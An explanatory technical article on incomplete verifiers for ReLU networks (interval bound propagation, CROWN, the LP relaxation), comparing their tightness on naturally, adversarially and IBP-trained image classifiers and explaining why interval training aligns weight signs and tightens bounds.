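# How a neural network's training method changes which incomplete verifier looks tightest

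## Interval, CROWN and LP bounds, and three ways to train a network

Neural network verification aims to prove what a trained network can and cannot output. Much of the field grew out of a weakness of image classifiers, which can switch their predicted class when the pixels change too little for a person to notice. Researchers call inputs altered this way adversarial examples. An attack algorithm can search for them, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight. A strong attack, run for 200 steps with 10 random restarts, failed to change the network's answer, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same limit that the network classified as a two.

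A verifier replaces the search with a proof that covers every permitted change at once. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or finds a counterexample. For networks built from ReLU neurons (defined below), this problem is NP-complete. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) notes that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, can need several hours for a network of 300 neurons. Incomplete verifiers compute guaranteed but approximate bounds on the outputs, so they may fail to prove a true property but never prove a false one. Interval bound propagation (IBP), CROWN and the linear-programming (LP) relaxation are all incomplete verifiers, and how they compare depends heavily on the network's training method.

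### The verification problem

Each layer of a ReLU network takes the previous layer's output h and computes z = Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of biases. Every layer except the last then applies the nonlinearity ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) to each entry of z. The last layer outputs one score, or logit, for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to each coordinate of a test input x₀, so the permitted inputs x form a box around x₀. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 lets each pixel change independently by up to a tenth of the full brightness range.

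The margin of the true class over another class j is the difference between their scores:

m_j(x) = z_true(x) − z_j(x).

The network is robust at x₀ if every margin stays positive over the whole box. A verifier computes a lower bound on each margin and verifies the input if all the bounds are positive. Otherwise, the box may contain an adversarial example, or the bounds may be too loose to rule one out.

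Verified error is the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies or that the verifier cannot prove robust. Lyu, Guo and colleagues point out in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) that verified error depends on the bounding method as well as on the network and the permitted perturbation. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues likewise define certified robustness, the share of inputs with a proof, as a function of the network's parameters, the perturbation radius and the certification method in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021).

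*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the choice of verifier can change the error bound for a single network. The network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. At ε = 0.03, an attack found adversarial examples for 4.17% of test inputs (including misclassified ones), so the true error under attack is at least that. A complete verifier with a one-hour time limit gave an upper bound of 5.78%, the LP relaxation gave 10.04%, and a faster approximation to the LP gave 13.40%.

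### Interval bound propagation

IBP bounds each neuron by one interval and moves the intervals forward through the network. It is convenient to describe a set of intervals by a vector of centres μ and a vector of radii r. At the input, μ = x₀ and every entry of r equals ε. As Gowal and colleagues set it out, a linear layer transforms them by

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The lower and upper ends are l = μ′ − r′ and u = μ′ + r′. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the neuron's output lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u), and these two ends supply the centre and radius for the next layer.

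Each of these steps is exact on its own, but combining them can make the bounds loose. Two neurons in the same layer receive the same input, and the input that maximizes one may keep the other near its minimum. A box of separate intervals doesn't capture this dependence, so the next layer's bounds must allow for combinations of values that no real input produces. In a deep network, this looseness can compound from layer to layer.

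Bounds on the margin between two scores can be refined at the last layer with little computation. Gowal and colleagues subtract the two rows of weights first and bound the margin as a single linear function of the hidden neurons. Bounding the scores separately and then subtracting the bounds loses information, because both scores depend on the same neurons.

IBP is appealing because it takes only about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes, with two matrix multiplications per linear layer.

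### CROWN

CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, propagates linear functions instead of intervals. The same bound is also called DeepPoly. CROWN starts from lower and upper bounds l and u on the input of each ReLU. A neuron is dead if u ≤ 0, because its output is always zero, and active if l ≥ 0, because the ReLU passes its input through unchanged. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable.

CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For dead and active neurons both lines coincide with the function itself, and nothing is lost. For an unstable neuron the upper line joins the two end points of the ReLU's graph,

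h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

and the lower line passes through the origin, h ≥ az, with a slope a that may take any value from 0 to 1 (usually 0 or 1, whichever encloses less area).

The bound on a margin then comes from working backwards:

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs, c·h + d.
2. Replace each output by one of its two lines. For a lower bound on the margin, a neuron with a positive coefficient in c gets its lower line and a neuron with a negative coefficient gets its upper line.
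3. The result is linear in that layer's z. Substitute z = Wh + b to make it linear in the outputs of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the input remains. The margin is now at least p·x + q for every x in the box.
5. Take the minimum of this linear function over the box, which has the closed form p·x₀ + q − ε‖p‖₁, where ‖p‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of p's entries.

CROWN adds different neurons' contributions to the same input coordinate in p before taking the minimum in the final step, so these contributions can cancel. This is how CROWN keeps the dependencies that IBP discards.

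The extra accuracy requires more time and memory. Step 2 needs l and u for every hidden neuron, and CROWN obtains them by running the same backward procedure for each layer, from the first onward. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues put the total at O(m²n³) operations, whereas two forward passes take on the order of mn². In their experiments, a network with over 10,000 neurons took about a minute on one processor core. Memory can be the harder limit. Lyu and colleagues found that CROWN used more than 12 GB to verify one small colour image from the CIFAR-10 dataset on a four-layer convolutional network.

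### The LP relaxation

The LP relaxation keeps more of the ReLU's shape. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, proposed replacing an unstable ReLU by three linear constraints:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together they form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Every other part of the network is already linear, so a linear programme can find a lower bound on a margin by minimising z_true − z_j subject to the input box, the layer equations and one triangle for each unstable neuron. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) in principle solves this problem once for each competing class, and verifies the input if every minimum is positive. Like CROWN, the linear programme treats dead and active neurons exactly.

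Wong and Kolter judged that running a standard solver for every example and class was intractable, so they derived a fast approximate bound. The triangles also need values for l and u, which Ehlers first took from interval arithmetic and then tightened with further linear programmes. To get the tightest result throughout, a verifier must solve two programmes for every hidden neuron, one for each end of its interval. Salman and colleagues did this on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on networks that were small even at the time.

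With the same l and u, the LP bound is never looser than CROWN's, because CROWN keeps one lower line for each unstable neuron and the LP keeps both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Salman and colleagues prove more generally that no method that relaxes each ReLU separately in this way can give a tighter bound than the LP, and they call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Other kinds of incomplete verifier can exceed it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), for example, gives a relaxation of a single neuron that is tighter than the triangle relaxation.

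### A worked example

Take one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 2),  h₂ = ReLU(0.5x + 2),  y = h₁ − h₂.

IBP bounds the first neuron's input by [1, 3] and the second's by [1.5, 2.5]. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. IBP then computes a lower bound on y of 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 and an upper bound of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

For y to reach 1.5, h₁ would have to equal 3, which requires x = 1, while h₂ equalled 1.5, which requires x = −1. CROWN rules this out. Both neurons are active, so each pair of lines collapses to the function itself, and backward substitution gives

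y = (x + 2) − (0.5x + 2) = 0.5x.

The constants and half of the x term cancel, leaving the bound [−0.5, 0.5], which is the exact range. The LP relaxation gives the same bound because there are no unstable neurons, and so no triangle relaxation to introduce error. The bound width, the upper bound minus the lower, is 3 for IBP and 1 for CROWN and LP.

A difference of this kind changes the verdict only when zero falls between the two bounds. For example, if a classifier's margin were y + 1, CROWN would give a lower bound of 0.5 and verify the input. IBP would give a lower bound of −0.5 and fail to verify it, even though the input is robust.

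### Three training losses

Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to minimise an average loss over labelled examples. For classifiers the usual choice is the cross-entropy ℓ, which is small when the true class's score is well above the others. Natural training minimises this loss on unperturbed inputs:

minimise over θ the average of ℓ(f(x), label),

where f(x) is the vector of scores. The radius ε appears nowhere in it, so nothing in the objective directly rewards robustness, let alone robustness that a verifier can prove.

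Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the loss. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the network minimises the loss at the worst permitted perturbation δ:

minimise over θ the average of max ℓ(f(x + δ), label), with every coordinate of δ at most ε in size.

The inner maximum is hard to compute exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves each input coordinate by a fixed step in whichever direction increases the loss, and clips the result back into the box. Training then updates the weights on the perturbed input. When the researchers restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered closely, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This evidence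 is empirical, since PGD gives only the loss at a point it has found, and the true worst case may be higher, as it was for the handwritten eight.

Certified training approaches the worst case from above, with a loss built from a verifier's bounds. In IBP training the verifier is interval propagation. Gowal and colleagues form a vector of worst-case logits ẑ(ε), in which the true class receives the lower end of its interval and every other class receives the upper end of its own. The loss mixes this vector with the ordinary scores z:

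L = κ ℓ(z, label) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ẑ(ε), label).

Cross-entropy rises when the true class's score falls or another class's score rises, so the loss on ẑ(ε) is at least as large as the loss at any point in the box. Making this loss small therefore guarantees a small loss throughout the box, a guarantee PGD cannot provide.

Interval bounds on an untrained network are very loose, and a loss dominated by them gives a poor training signal. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with κ = 1 and ε = 0, where the loss is just the natural loss. They then gradually lower κ to 1/2 and slowly raise ε to a target training radius. In ablation experiments, they found that the schedule for ε was necessary. Training at a larger radius than the test radius often helps. Their best IBP network for MNIST at a test radius of 0.3 was trained at 0.4.

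Speed is a major reason to train with interval bounds. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per pass through the data for natural training, 3.5 seconds for IBP training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven PGD steps, and 2 minutes for certified training on a bound derived from the LP.

Gradient descent can reduce the IBP loss ℓ(ẑ(ε), label) either by making the classifier more robust or by finding weights on which interval arithmetic is accurate. Natural and adversarial training lack this second route. In the small example above, changing the sign of one weight makes the output y = h₁ + h₂. The IBP interval, which was three times too wide, becomes [2.5, 5.5], which is the exact range and matches CROWN's result.

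This makes rankings of verifiers harder to interpret. Jovanović and colleagues note that one relaxation can be proved tighter than another on every network for only a few pairs. For most pairs the ranking is empirical, and the score they use to measure tightness varies with the network and its training method. They compare methods on one fixed, naturally trained network. It is therefore unclear whether tightness is a property of the verifier alone or of the verifier and the network together.

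## How large the gap between methods is on each kind of network

On naturally trained networks, CROWN's bounds can be several orders of magnitude narrower than IBP's. They can also be much narrower on adversarially trained networks, often by an even larger factor. On most of the IBP-trained networks below, replacing IBP with a verifier that needs much more computation lowers verified error by less than one percentage point.

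### Three measures of the gap

Researchers report the gap as a difference in bound width, in verified error, or in the range of radii over which a verifier succeeds. The gap between the same two verifiers can look very different depending on the measure.

Suppose a margin equals 10 on the unperturbed image. At a large radius, IBP might give a lower bound of −5,000 and CROWN one of −50. These bounds differ by a factor of 100, but neither verifies the image, and if every test image were like this one, both methods would have a verified error of 100%. At a very small radius, the bounds might be 9 and 9.9, and both methods would verify the image. Verified error differs between the methods only at intermediate radii, where zero falls between the two bounds, as in the earlier worked example.

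Jovanović and colleagues try to certify the test set at 100 radii rather than one, plot the percentage of images certified against ε, and measure the area under the curve. Dividing this area by 100, to convert percentages to fractions, gives the average length of the range of radii over which the verifier certifies an image. If a verifier that succeeds at one radius also succeeds at every smaller one, this is the average certified radius, with misclassified images counting as zero.

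CROWN's bounds loosen as ε grows and more neurons become unstable, so even if IBP's bounds are a hundred times wider at a given ε, the largest radius CROWN certifies may be only a few times larger than IBP's.

### Naturally trained networks

Lyu and colleagues measured bound widths on a naturally trained MNIST classifier with four convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer. At each radius tested, they averaged the width over the ten output scores and 100 test images. CROWN's bounds were several orders of magnitude tighter than IBP's. CROWN took 0.25 seconds per image on a graphics processor, about 42 times as long as IBP's 0.006 seconds.

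CROWN's result depends on how it chooses the lower line for an unstable ReLU. Its usual choice between slopes 0 and 1 is called the adaptive rule, while the tight rule always picks the constant zero. On this network the adaptive rule usually gave the narrower bounds. (On IBP-trained networks it can make CROWN looser than IBP, for reasons a later section explains.)

The experiment also included a faster method, linear bound propagation (LBP). Like CROWN, LBP bounds each neuron by linear functions of the input, but it builds them forwards from the previous layer's functions instead of substituting back to the input each time. It took 0.027 seconds per image, and its bounds were tighter than IBP's.

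LBP is useful for larger networks, where full CROWN becomes impractical. The *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* describe a second comparison, on a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers. The researchers left out CROWN because it again exceeded the graphics card's memory and took about half an hour per image on an ordinary processor. They ran LBP and CROWN-LBP, a hybrid that bounds the hidden neurons with LBP and then uses CROWN's backward substitution for the outputs. Both were one to three orders of magnitude tighter than their interval-based counterparts across a broad range of radii. Lyu and colleagues prove that under the tight rule, full CROWN is never looser than either method, so including it with that rule would not have narrowed the gap.

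CROWN-IBP, one of those interval-based counterparts, uses backward substitution for the outputs but takes the hidden neurons' bounds from IBP. CROWN-LBP differs only in how it gets those hidden bounds, yet it was at least ten times tighter. So on a naturally trained network, much of a linear method's benefit depends on tight bounds in the hidden layers too.

These widths describe individual scores, but verification depends on margins, so the widths alone don't show how many images a method will verify. The areas that Jovanović and colleagues report come closer to measuring that. On a naturally trained three-layer MNIST network, the area was 0.73 for IBP and 3.36 for CROWN, which is 4.6 times as large. These areas correspond to average certified radii of 0.0073 and 0.0336.

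DeepZ, another linear method, scored 3.00. It uses CROWN's upper line for an unstable neuron and a parallel lower line through the origin. Jovanović and colleagues note that DeepZ is equivalent to the fast bound that Wong and Kolter derived from the LP, so the DeepZ figures also apply to that bound.

They repeated the measurement on eight networks, three of them convolutional MNIST networks that differ only in how they were trained:

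| Network | Training | IBP | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | CROWN | CROWN ÷ IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | Natural | 0.73 | 2.15 | 3.00 | 3.36 | 4.6 |
| MNIST, convolutional | PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.91 | 4.20 | 9.21 | 9.77 | 10.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | PGD, ε = 0.3 | 1.94 | 8.85 | 20.97 | 22.75 | 11.7 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Natural | 0.47 | 1.50 | 2.63 | 2.86 | 6.1 |
| MNIST, fully connected | PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.63 | 2.73 | 6.21 | 6.74 | 10.7 |
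| MNIST, fully connected | PGD, ε = 0.3 | 2.22 | 13.55 | 21.57 | 22.63 | 10.2 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | Natural | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Natural | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 14 |

The order of IBP, DeepZ and CROWN is the same in every row, with IBP last and CROWN first. The size of the gap varies a good deal, however, even among the naturally trained networks. (The CIFAR-10 ratio is only rough, because rounding matters when the IBP area is as small as 0.02.)

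Verified error can hide a large gap between methods, as the CIFAR-10 row shows. The average certified radius is about 0.0002 for IBP and 0.0028 for CROWN, both below 1/255, the smallest step in an eight-bit image. Because CROWN's average is so small, it could certify at most about 9% of the images at the common benchmark radius of 8/255. Verified errors at that radius would make the two methods look almost equally useless, although CROWN's average certified radius is more than ten times larger.

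### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack and also helps the linear verifiers, but it helps IBP much less. On the convolutional MNIST network, PGD training at ε = 0.3 raised CROWN's average certified radius from 0.034 to 0.23, while IBP's rose only from 0.007 to 0.019. Jovanović and colleagues tested the natural network only up to a radius of 0.07 and the PGD-trained one up to 0.4, so the areas in different rows aren't on the same scale. The ratios within a row are safer to compare, and they are higher after adversarial training for both MNIST architectures.

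The hBox relaxation, tested in the same experiment, helps to show where IBP loses precision. Like IBP, it encloses each unstable neuron between two constants, but it also keeps the dependencies between neurons through linear layers and active neurons, which makes it provably tighter. On the network trained at ε = 0.3, its area was 10.45, against 1.94 for IBP and 22.75 for CROWN. Keeping those dependencies multiplies the area by more than five, without any change in how the verifier treats unstable neurons. On the naturally trained version of the network, keeping them raises the area only from 0.73 to 1.76.

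CROWN beats IBP on these networks but is still a poor verifier of them at large radii. At ε = 0.3, PGD failed to change the answer on 91.0% of the test images. CROWN certified 11.9%, the most of any method in the experiment. When Jovanović and colleagues trained the same architecture with IBP instead, IBP alone certified 86.8% at that radius. So changing the training method raised the certified share far more than switching among these verifiers could on the adversarially trained network.

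Gowal and colleagues had the same difficulty with their adversarially trained networks, even though they used much stronger tools, a complete verifier and, when it ran out of time, the LP. For an MNIST network trained at ε = 0.4 and tested at 0.3, the PGD attack error was only 3.73%, but within the time limit they could not prove any bound on the error below the trivial 100%. They report the same result for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street.

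A verified error of 100% doesn't show how robust a network is. It is also little help in comparing incomplete verifiers, because two methods can both have a verified error of 100% while one gives far narrower bounds than the other.

### IBP-trained networks

The gap largely disappears when training penalises wide intervals. Gowal and colleagues first illustrated this on a toy problem with 13 points in a plane, using a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. At several stages of training, they sampled inputs densely from the box around one point, plotted the resulting outputs, and drew the IBP box around them. The IBP box was very loose at first and tightened during training.

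For image classifiers, they compared IBP's verified error with that of a two-stage procedure they call a cascade. The first stage was a complete verifier, a mixed-integer programme (MIP) that represents each ReLU exactly. If the solver had not finished an image within ten minutes, they tried the LP relaxation. An image that neither stage could settle counted as an error. The next table gives both verified errors for each of their best IBP-trained networks, along with the error under a PGD attack.

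| Dataset | Training ε | Test ε | PGD error | Cascade | IBP | IBP minus cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.11% | 2.23% | 2.92% | 0.69 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.90% | 4.48% | 4.53% | 0.05 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.12% | 8.05% | 8.21% | 0.16 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10.34% | 14.88% | 15.01% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2/255 | 2/255 | 45.09% | 49.98% | 55.88% | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.8/255 | 8/255 | 65.23% | 67.96% | 68.44% | 0.48 |
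| SVHN | 0.011 | 0.01 | 32.46% | 37.60% | 39.35% | 1.75 |

In five of the seven rows, IBP comes within 0.7 percentage points of the cascade. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the cascade verified 32.04% of the test images and IBP verified 31.56%. The verified error is high, but using IBP instead of the cascade accounts for only 0.48 percentage points of it.

CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is a clear exception. IBP verified 44.12% of the images and the cascade verified 50.02%, so IBP missed more than a tenth of the images the cascade could verify. This is also the only setting in which Gowal and colleagues found IBP training worse than certified training with Wong and Kolter's bound. They suggest that Wong and Kolter's bound gives better feedback during training when the radius is small. Among the MNIST networks, the one trained at the smallest radius also has the largest gap. Seven results on three datasets can't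 establish a rule, but they suggest that training at a small radius does less to tighten a network's intervals.

In all but one row, the training radius is larger than the test radius. This could make IBP look better, since training has tightened the intervals for that larger radius. It can't fully explain the small gaps, because the gap is only 0.13 points even for the MNIST network trained and tested at radius 0.4.

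The cascade would give the exact error if the MIP solver always finished, but every image on which it times out raises the cascade's figure. Gowal and colleagues report timeouts only for a small MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's approach, where the solver timed out on 3, 18 and 58 of 10,000 images at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They give no count for the IBP-trained networks in the table. At ε = 0.4, the attack error is 4.54 points below the cascade's figure, and part of that difference may come from robust images that the solver could not settle in time.

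Close verified errors also don't guarantee close bounds, because a tighter method might raise every margin's lower bound substantially without moving many of those bounds above zero. Lyu and colleagues compared the margin bounds on a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at 8.8/255 and tested at 8/255. The average lower bound was 2.125 with IBP and 2.152 with CROWN-LBP using the tight rule, and verified error fell only from 70.10% to 69.98%. On a naturally trained network of the same architecture, CROWN-LBP's bounds were at least ten times tighter than CROWN-IBP's.

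The *Supplementary Materials* repeat the comparison on two smaller MNIST architectures trained with IBP at ε = 0.4. At the same test radius, the medium network's verified error was 15.85% with IBP and 15.84% with CROWN-LBP, and the small network's was 18.25% and 18.22%. The corresponding figures for the largest MNIST network, 14.80% and 16.13%, come from separately trained copies of the network, so they can't be used to compare the two verifiers.

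### Where the LP bound must lie

None of these experiments reports a verified error for the LP on its own, but the results still limit how much it could improve on IBP. Suppose that the LP starts from bounds l and u on every hidden neuron that are at least as tight as IBP's, and that it keeps each neuron's input z between them. IBP's own intervals meet this condition, so the cheapest version of the LP qualifies. Its lower bound on a margin must then lie between IBP's bound and the true minimum:

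- **It can't exceed the true minimum.** Running the network on any permitted input produces values that satisfy every constraint in the LP. The LP therefore minimises the margin over a set that contains all the real outcomes, and possibly others.
- **It can't fall below IBP's bound.** In any solution the LP allows, each hidden output h lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). For an unstable neuron, the constraint h ≥ 0 gives the lower end, and the triangle's upper line reaches its highest value, u, when z = u. IBP minimises the same margin over all combinations of values in its own intervals, which are at least as wide. The LP searches only some of those combinations, so its minimum can't be lower.

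In terms of verified error the order reverses: the exact error is the lowest, IBP's is the highest, and the LP's lies somewhere between.

The cascade puts a number on this limit, even with its timeouts, because it tries the LP on every image that the MIP solver fails to settle. As long as the LP itself finishes, the cascade verifies every image that this LP could verify, so the last column of the table is an upper bound on the LP's advantage over IBP. That advantage is at most 13 images out of 10,000 for MNIST at ε = 0.4 and at most 48 images for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

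Other relaxations could do better than the LP in the cascade, for instance by computing tighter hidden bounds. Jovanović and colleagues mention β-CROWN, a later version of CROWN that can beat the triangle LP on naturally trained networks, but only because it optimises its hidden bounds while the LP's bounds stay fixed. On an IBP-trained network, such a method might verify some of the images on which the cascade timed out.

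The PGD error sets a firmer limit, because no sound verifier can verify an image for which an attack has found an adversarial example. This limit allows a larger gap, with verified error at most 4.67 percentage points below IBP's for MNIST at ε = 0.4 and 3.21 points below for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. It can also be calculated when a complete verifier is too slow to run. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and could verify it only with IBP. At ε = 1/255, its verified error was 93.87% and its PGD error was 90.88%, so a perfect verifier could lower the verified error by at most 2.99 points.

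The LP isn't always so close to the exact answer. On the small MNIST network from Salman and colleagues, its verified error was well above the complete verifier's. Among the IBP-trained networks, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 leaves the most room for a better relaxation. The cascade verified 590 more images than IBP there, but the published totals don't show how many of these the LP could have verified without the MIP solver.

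## How interval training aligns weight signs and makes interval bounds tight

IBP loses precision when an input affects an output along several paths through the network and the effects partly cancel. Training on interval bounds penalises these cancelling paths, so the trained network has fewer of them. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) analyses this mechanism mathematically in linear networks, where the exact output range has a simple formula, and then measures it in ReLU networks. The mechanism also matters for methods other than pure IBP training, since *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as central to all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods.

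### Cancelling paths in a linear network

A deep linear network is a stack of layers with no ReLU between them:

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x.

The formula omits biases because they shift the output box without changing its width. A linear network can only compute a linear function, but IBP still propagates bounds through it layer by layer and loses dependencies, as it does in a ReLU network. A ReLU network is also linear over any box where no neuron is unstable.

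The exact radius, which is half the width of the smallest box containing the true outputs, comes from multiplying the matrices first and taking absolute values afterwards. IBP does these steps in the opposite order:

exact radius = |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε,  IBP radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₂||W₁| ε.

Here ε is a vector with the perturbation radius in every entry. Both boxes are centred on the output for the unperturbed input.

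Each entry of the product W_L ⋯ W₁ is a sum over paths from one input to one output, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. The exact radius uses the absolute value of this sum, after positive and negative contributions have cancelled. IBP takes the absolute value of each weight before multiplying, so every path widens the interval. In a linear network, this lost cancellation is the only source of error.

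The worked example from the first section had h₁ = ReLU(x + 2), h₂ = ReLU(0.5x + 2) and y = h₁ − h₂, with x between −1 and 1. Both neurons are always active on this box, so the network is linear there. The path through h₁ contributes 1 to the slope and the path through h₂ contributes −0.5. The exact radius of the output interval is |1 − 0.5| = 0.5, but IBP adds the absolute values and gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

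Changing the sign to get y = h₁ + h₂ makes the contributions 1 and 0.5. They don't cancel, so both radii equal 1.5, which is why IBP's interval for this output, [2.5, 5.5], was exact.

### Propagation tightness

Mao and colleagues measure the loss of precision by propagation tightness, written τ:

τ = width of the smallest box containing the true outputs ÷ width of the IBP box.

Each output has its own τ between 0 and 1, and IBP is exact when τ is 1. In the example, τ is 1/3 for h₁ − h₂ and 1 for h₁ + h₂.

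Bounds can become narrower without becoming tighter. Multiplying all the weights in a linear network's last layer by 0.01 makes the IBP box a hundred times narrower, but the exact box shrinks by the same factor, so τ stays the same.

The value of τ also depends on which outputs it describes. Suppose a classifier has the two scores s₁ = h₁ + h₂ and s₂ = 2h₁. All the paths are positive, so IBP bounds each score exactly. But the margin s₁ − s₂ equals h₂ − h₁, and IBP's interval for it is three times too wide, even after merging the subtraction into the last layer. The relevant τ for verification is therefore the one computed for the margins.

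### The sign condition

In a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact for every input box if and only if all nonzero path contributions between any given input and output have the same sign. That is, for each input j and output i, the products (W₂)ᵢₖ(W₁)ₖⱼ must be either all non-negative or all non-positive across all hidden neurons k.

A network with no negative weights satisfies this condition, but this restriction considerably limits what it can compute. Negative weights are allowed as long as the paths agree in sign. For example, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of one hidden neuron leaves every path's contribution unchanged.

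Even so, the condition is strict. Four paths through any given hidden neuron connect two inputs to two outputs. These paths use four weights, two into the neuron and two out of it, and each weight appears in two of the paths. The product of the four paths' contributions is therefore a square, which is positive if none of the weights is zero. If all paths between the same input and output agree in sign, the four corresponding entries of W₂W₁ must also have a positive product.

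A poster by Mao and colleagues gives a matrix that fails this test, with rows (1, 2) and (−3, 4), because the product of its entries is −24. No two-layer linear network whose weights are all non-zero can compute this function and have exact IBP bounds.

If interval bounds are tight, the signs of one row and one column of a d × d product matrix with no zero weights determine all the others. Only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are then free, or 19 out of 100 when d = 10. Any two outputs must respond either in the same direction to every input or in opposite directions to every input. Among any three class scores, at least two would therefore respond in the same direction to every pixel. This is why Mao and colleagues describe tightness as a strong form of regularisation, meaning that it limits the functions a network can learn.

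Zero weights can prevent cancellation by removing paths between inputs and outputs. Suppose the first layer copies each input to its own hidden neuron and the second layer is the matrix from the poster. Then only one path with a non-zero contribution connects each input to each output, so nothing can cancel and IBP is exact. Dead neurons in a ReLU network remove paths in a similar way.

With more than two layers there are more paths that have to agree, and the condition becomes stricter still.

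### Tightness before training

A newly initialised network has random weights, so about half of its paths are positive and half are negative. Mao and colleagues calculate the effect for a two-layer linear network with d hidden neurons and independent Gaussian weights with mean zero.

Suppose for simplicity that the weights have standard deviation 1. The average size of each weight is √(2/π), so each path adds 2/π on average to an entry of IBP's matrix, and d paths add 2d/π. In the exact matrix, the d contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. Their sum has an average size of only about √(2d/π). Dividing the second figure by the first gives √(π/(2d)). The exact result, as a ratio of expected widths, is

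τ(d) = √π Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d Γ(d/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Tightness falls in proportion to 1/√d, and at a width of 500 it is about 0.056. IBP's box is then about 18 times as wide as the exact one.

Depth is much more damaging because the losses multiply. Mao and colleagues group the layers into pairs and show that each pair contributes a factor of at most τ(d), where d is now the smallest hidden width. For L layers this gives

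τ ≤ τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For six layers with a hidden width of 500, the bound is 0.056³, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. On average, the IBP box is over 5,000 times as wide as the exact one, and possibly more, since this is only an upper limit on τ.

The standard deviation of the weights doesn't appear in these results, so rescaling the initial weights can't raise τ. Many IBP-based methods use an initialisation that Shi and colleagues designed in 2021 to keep the IBP box about the same width from layer to layer. With this initialisation, Mao and colleagues found that the IBP loss improved slightly as they added layers while τ fell exponentially, so a good IBP loss doesn't show that the IBP bounds are accurate.

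ReLUs change the calculation only slightly at this stage. For a given input, about half of a random layer's neurons are inactive, which halves the number of paths. In a wide two-layer network, this multiplies τ by √2, or about 1.414. Simulations on MNIST gave 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. In deeper convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues again found that τ fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, with or without ReLUs.

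### How the IBP loss changes the weights

The small example shows how training can raise τ again. Give the second hidden neuron an adjustable output weight v, so that y = h₁ + vh₂. The two paths now contribute 1 and 0.5v:

| v | Exact radius | IBP radius | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Suppose training starts at v = −1. Reducing the IBP radius moves v towards 0, which removes the cancelling path. The exact radius has doubled by the time v reaches 0, so the output becomes more sensitive to x while IBP's interval narrows. Reducing the exact radius instead moves v towards −2, where the two paths cancel completely. The output then no longer depends on x, but IBP's interval is wider than at v = −1 and τ is 0.

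Adversarial training depends on the outputs the network can actually produce, so it does not discourage cancellation. This may help explain why the ratio of CROWN's average certified radius to IBP's was higher for the PGD-trained MNIST networks than for the naturally trained ones. However, the example varies only one weight and covers only the radius, while real training also changes the classifier's scores on unperturbed inputs.

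Mao and colleagues prove a more general result for deep linear networks. They divide the IBP training loss into the ordinary loss on unperturbed inputs and the extra loss from the width of the IBP box. Under certain assumptions, a small enough gradient-descent step on the extra loss cannot reduce τ, apart from effects that are negligible for very small steps.

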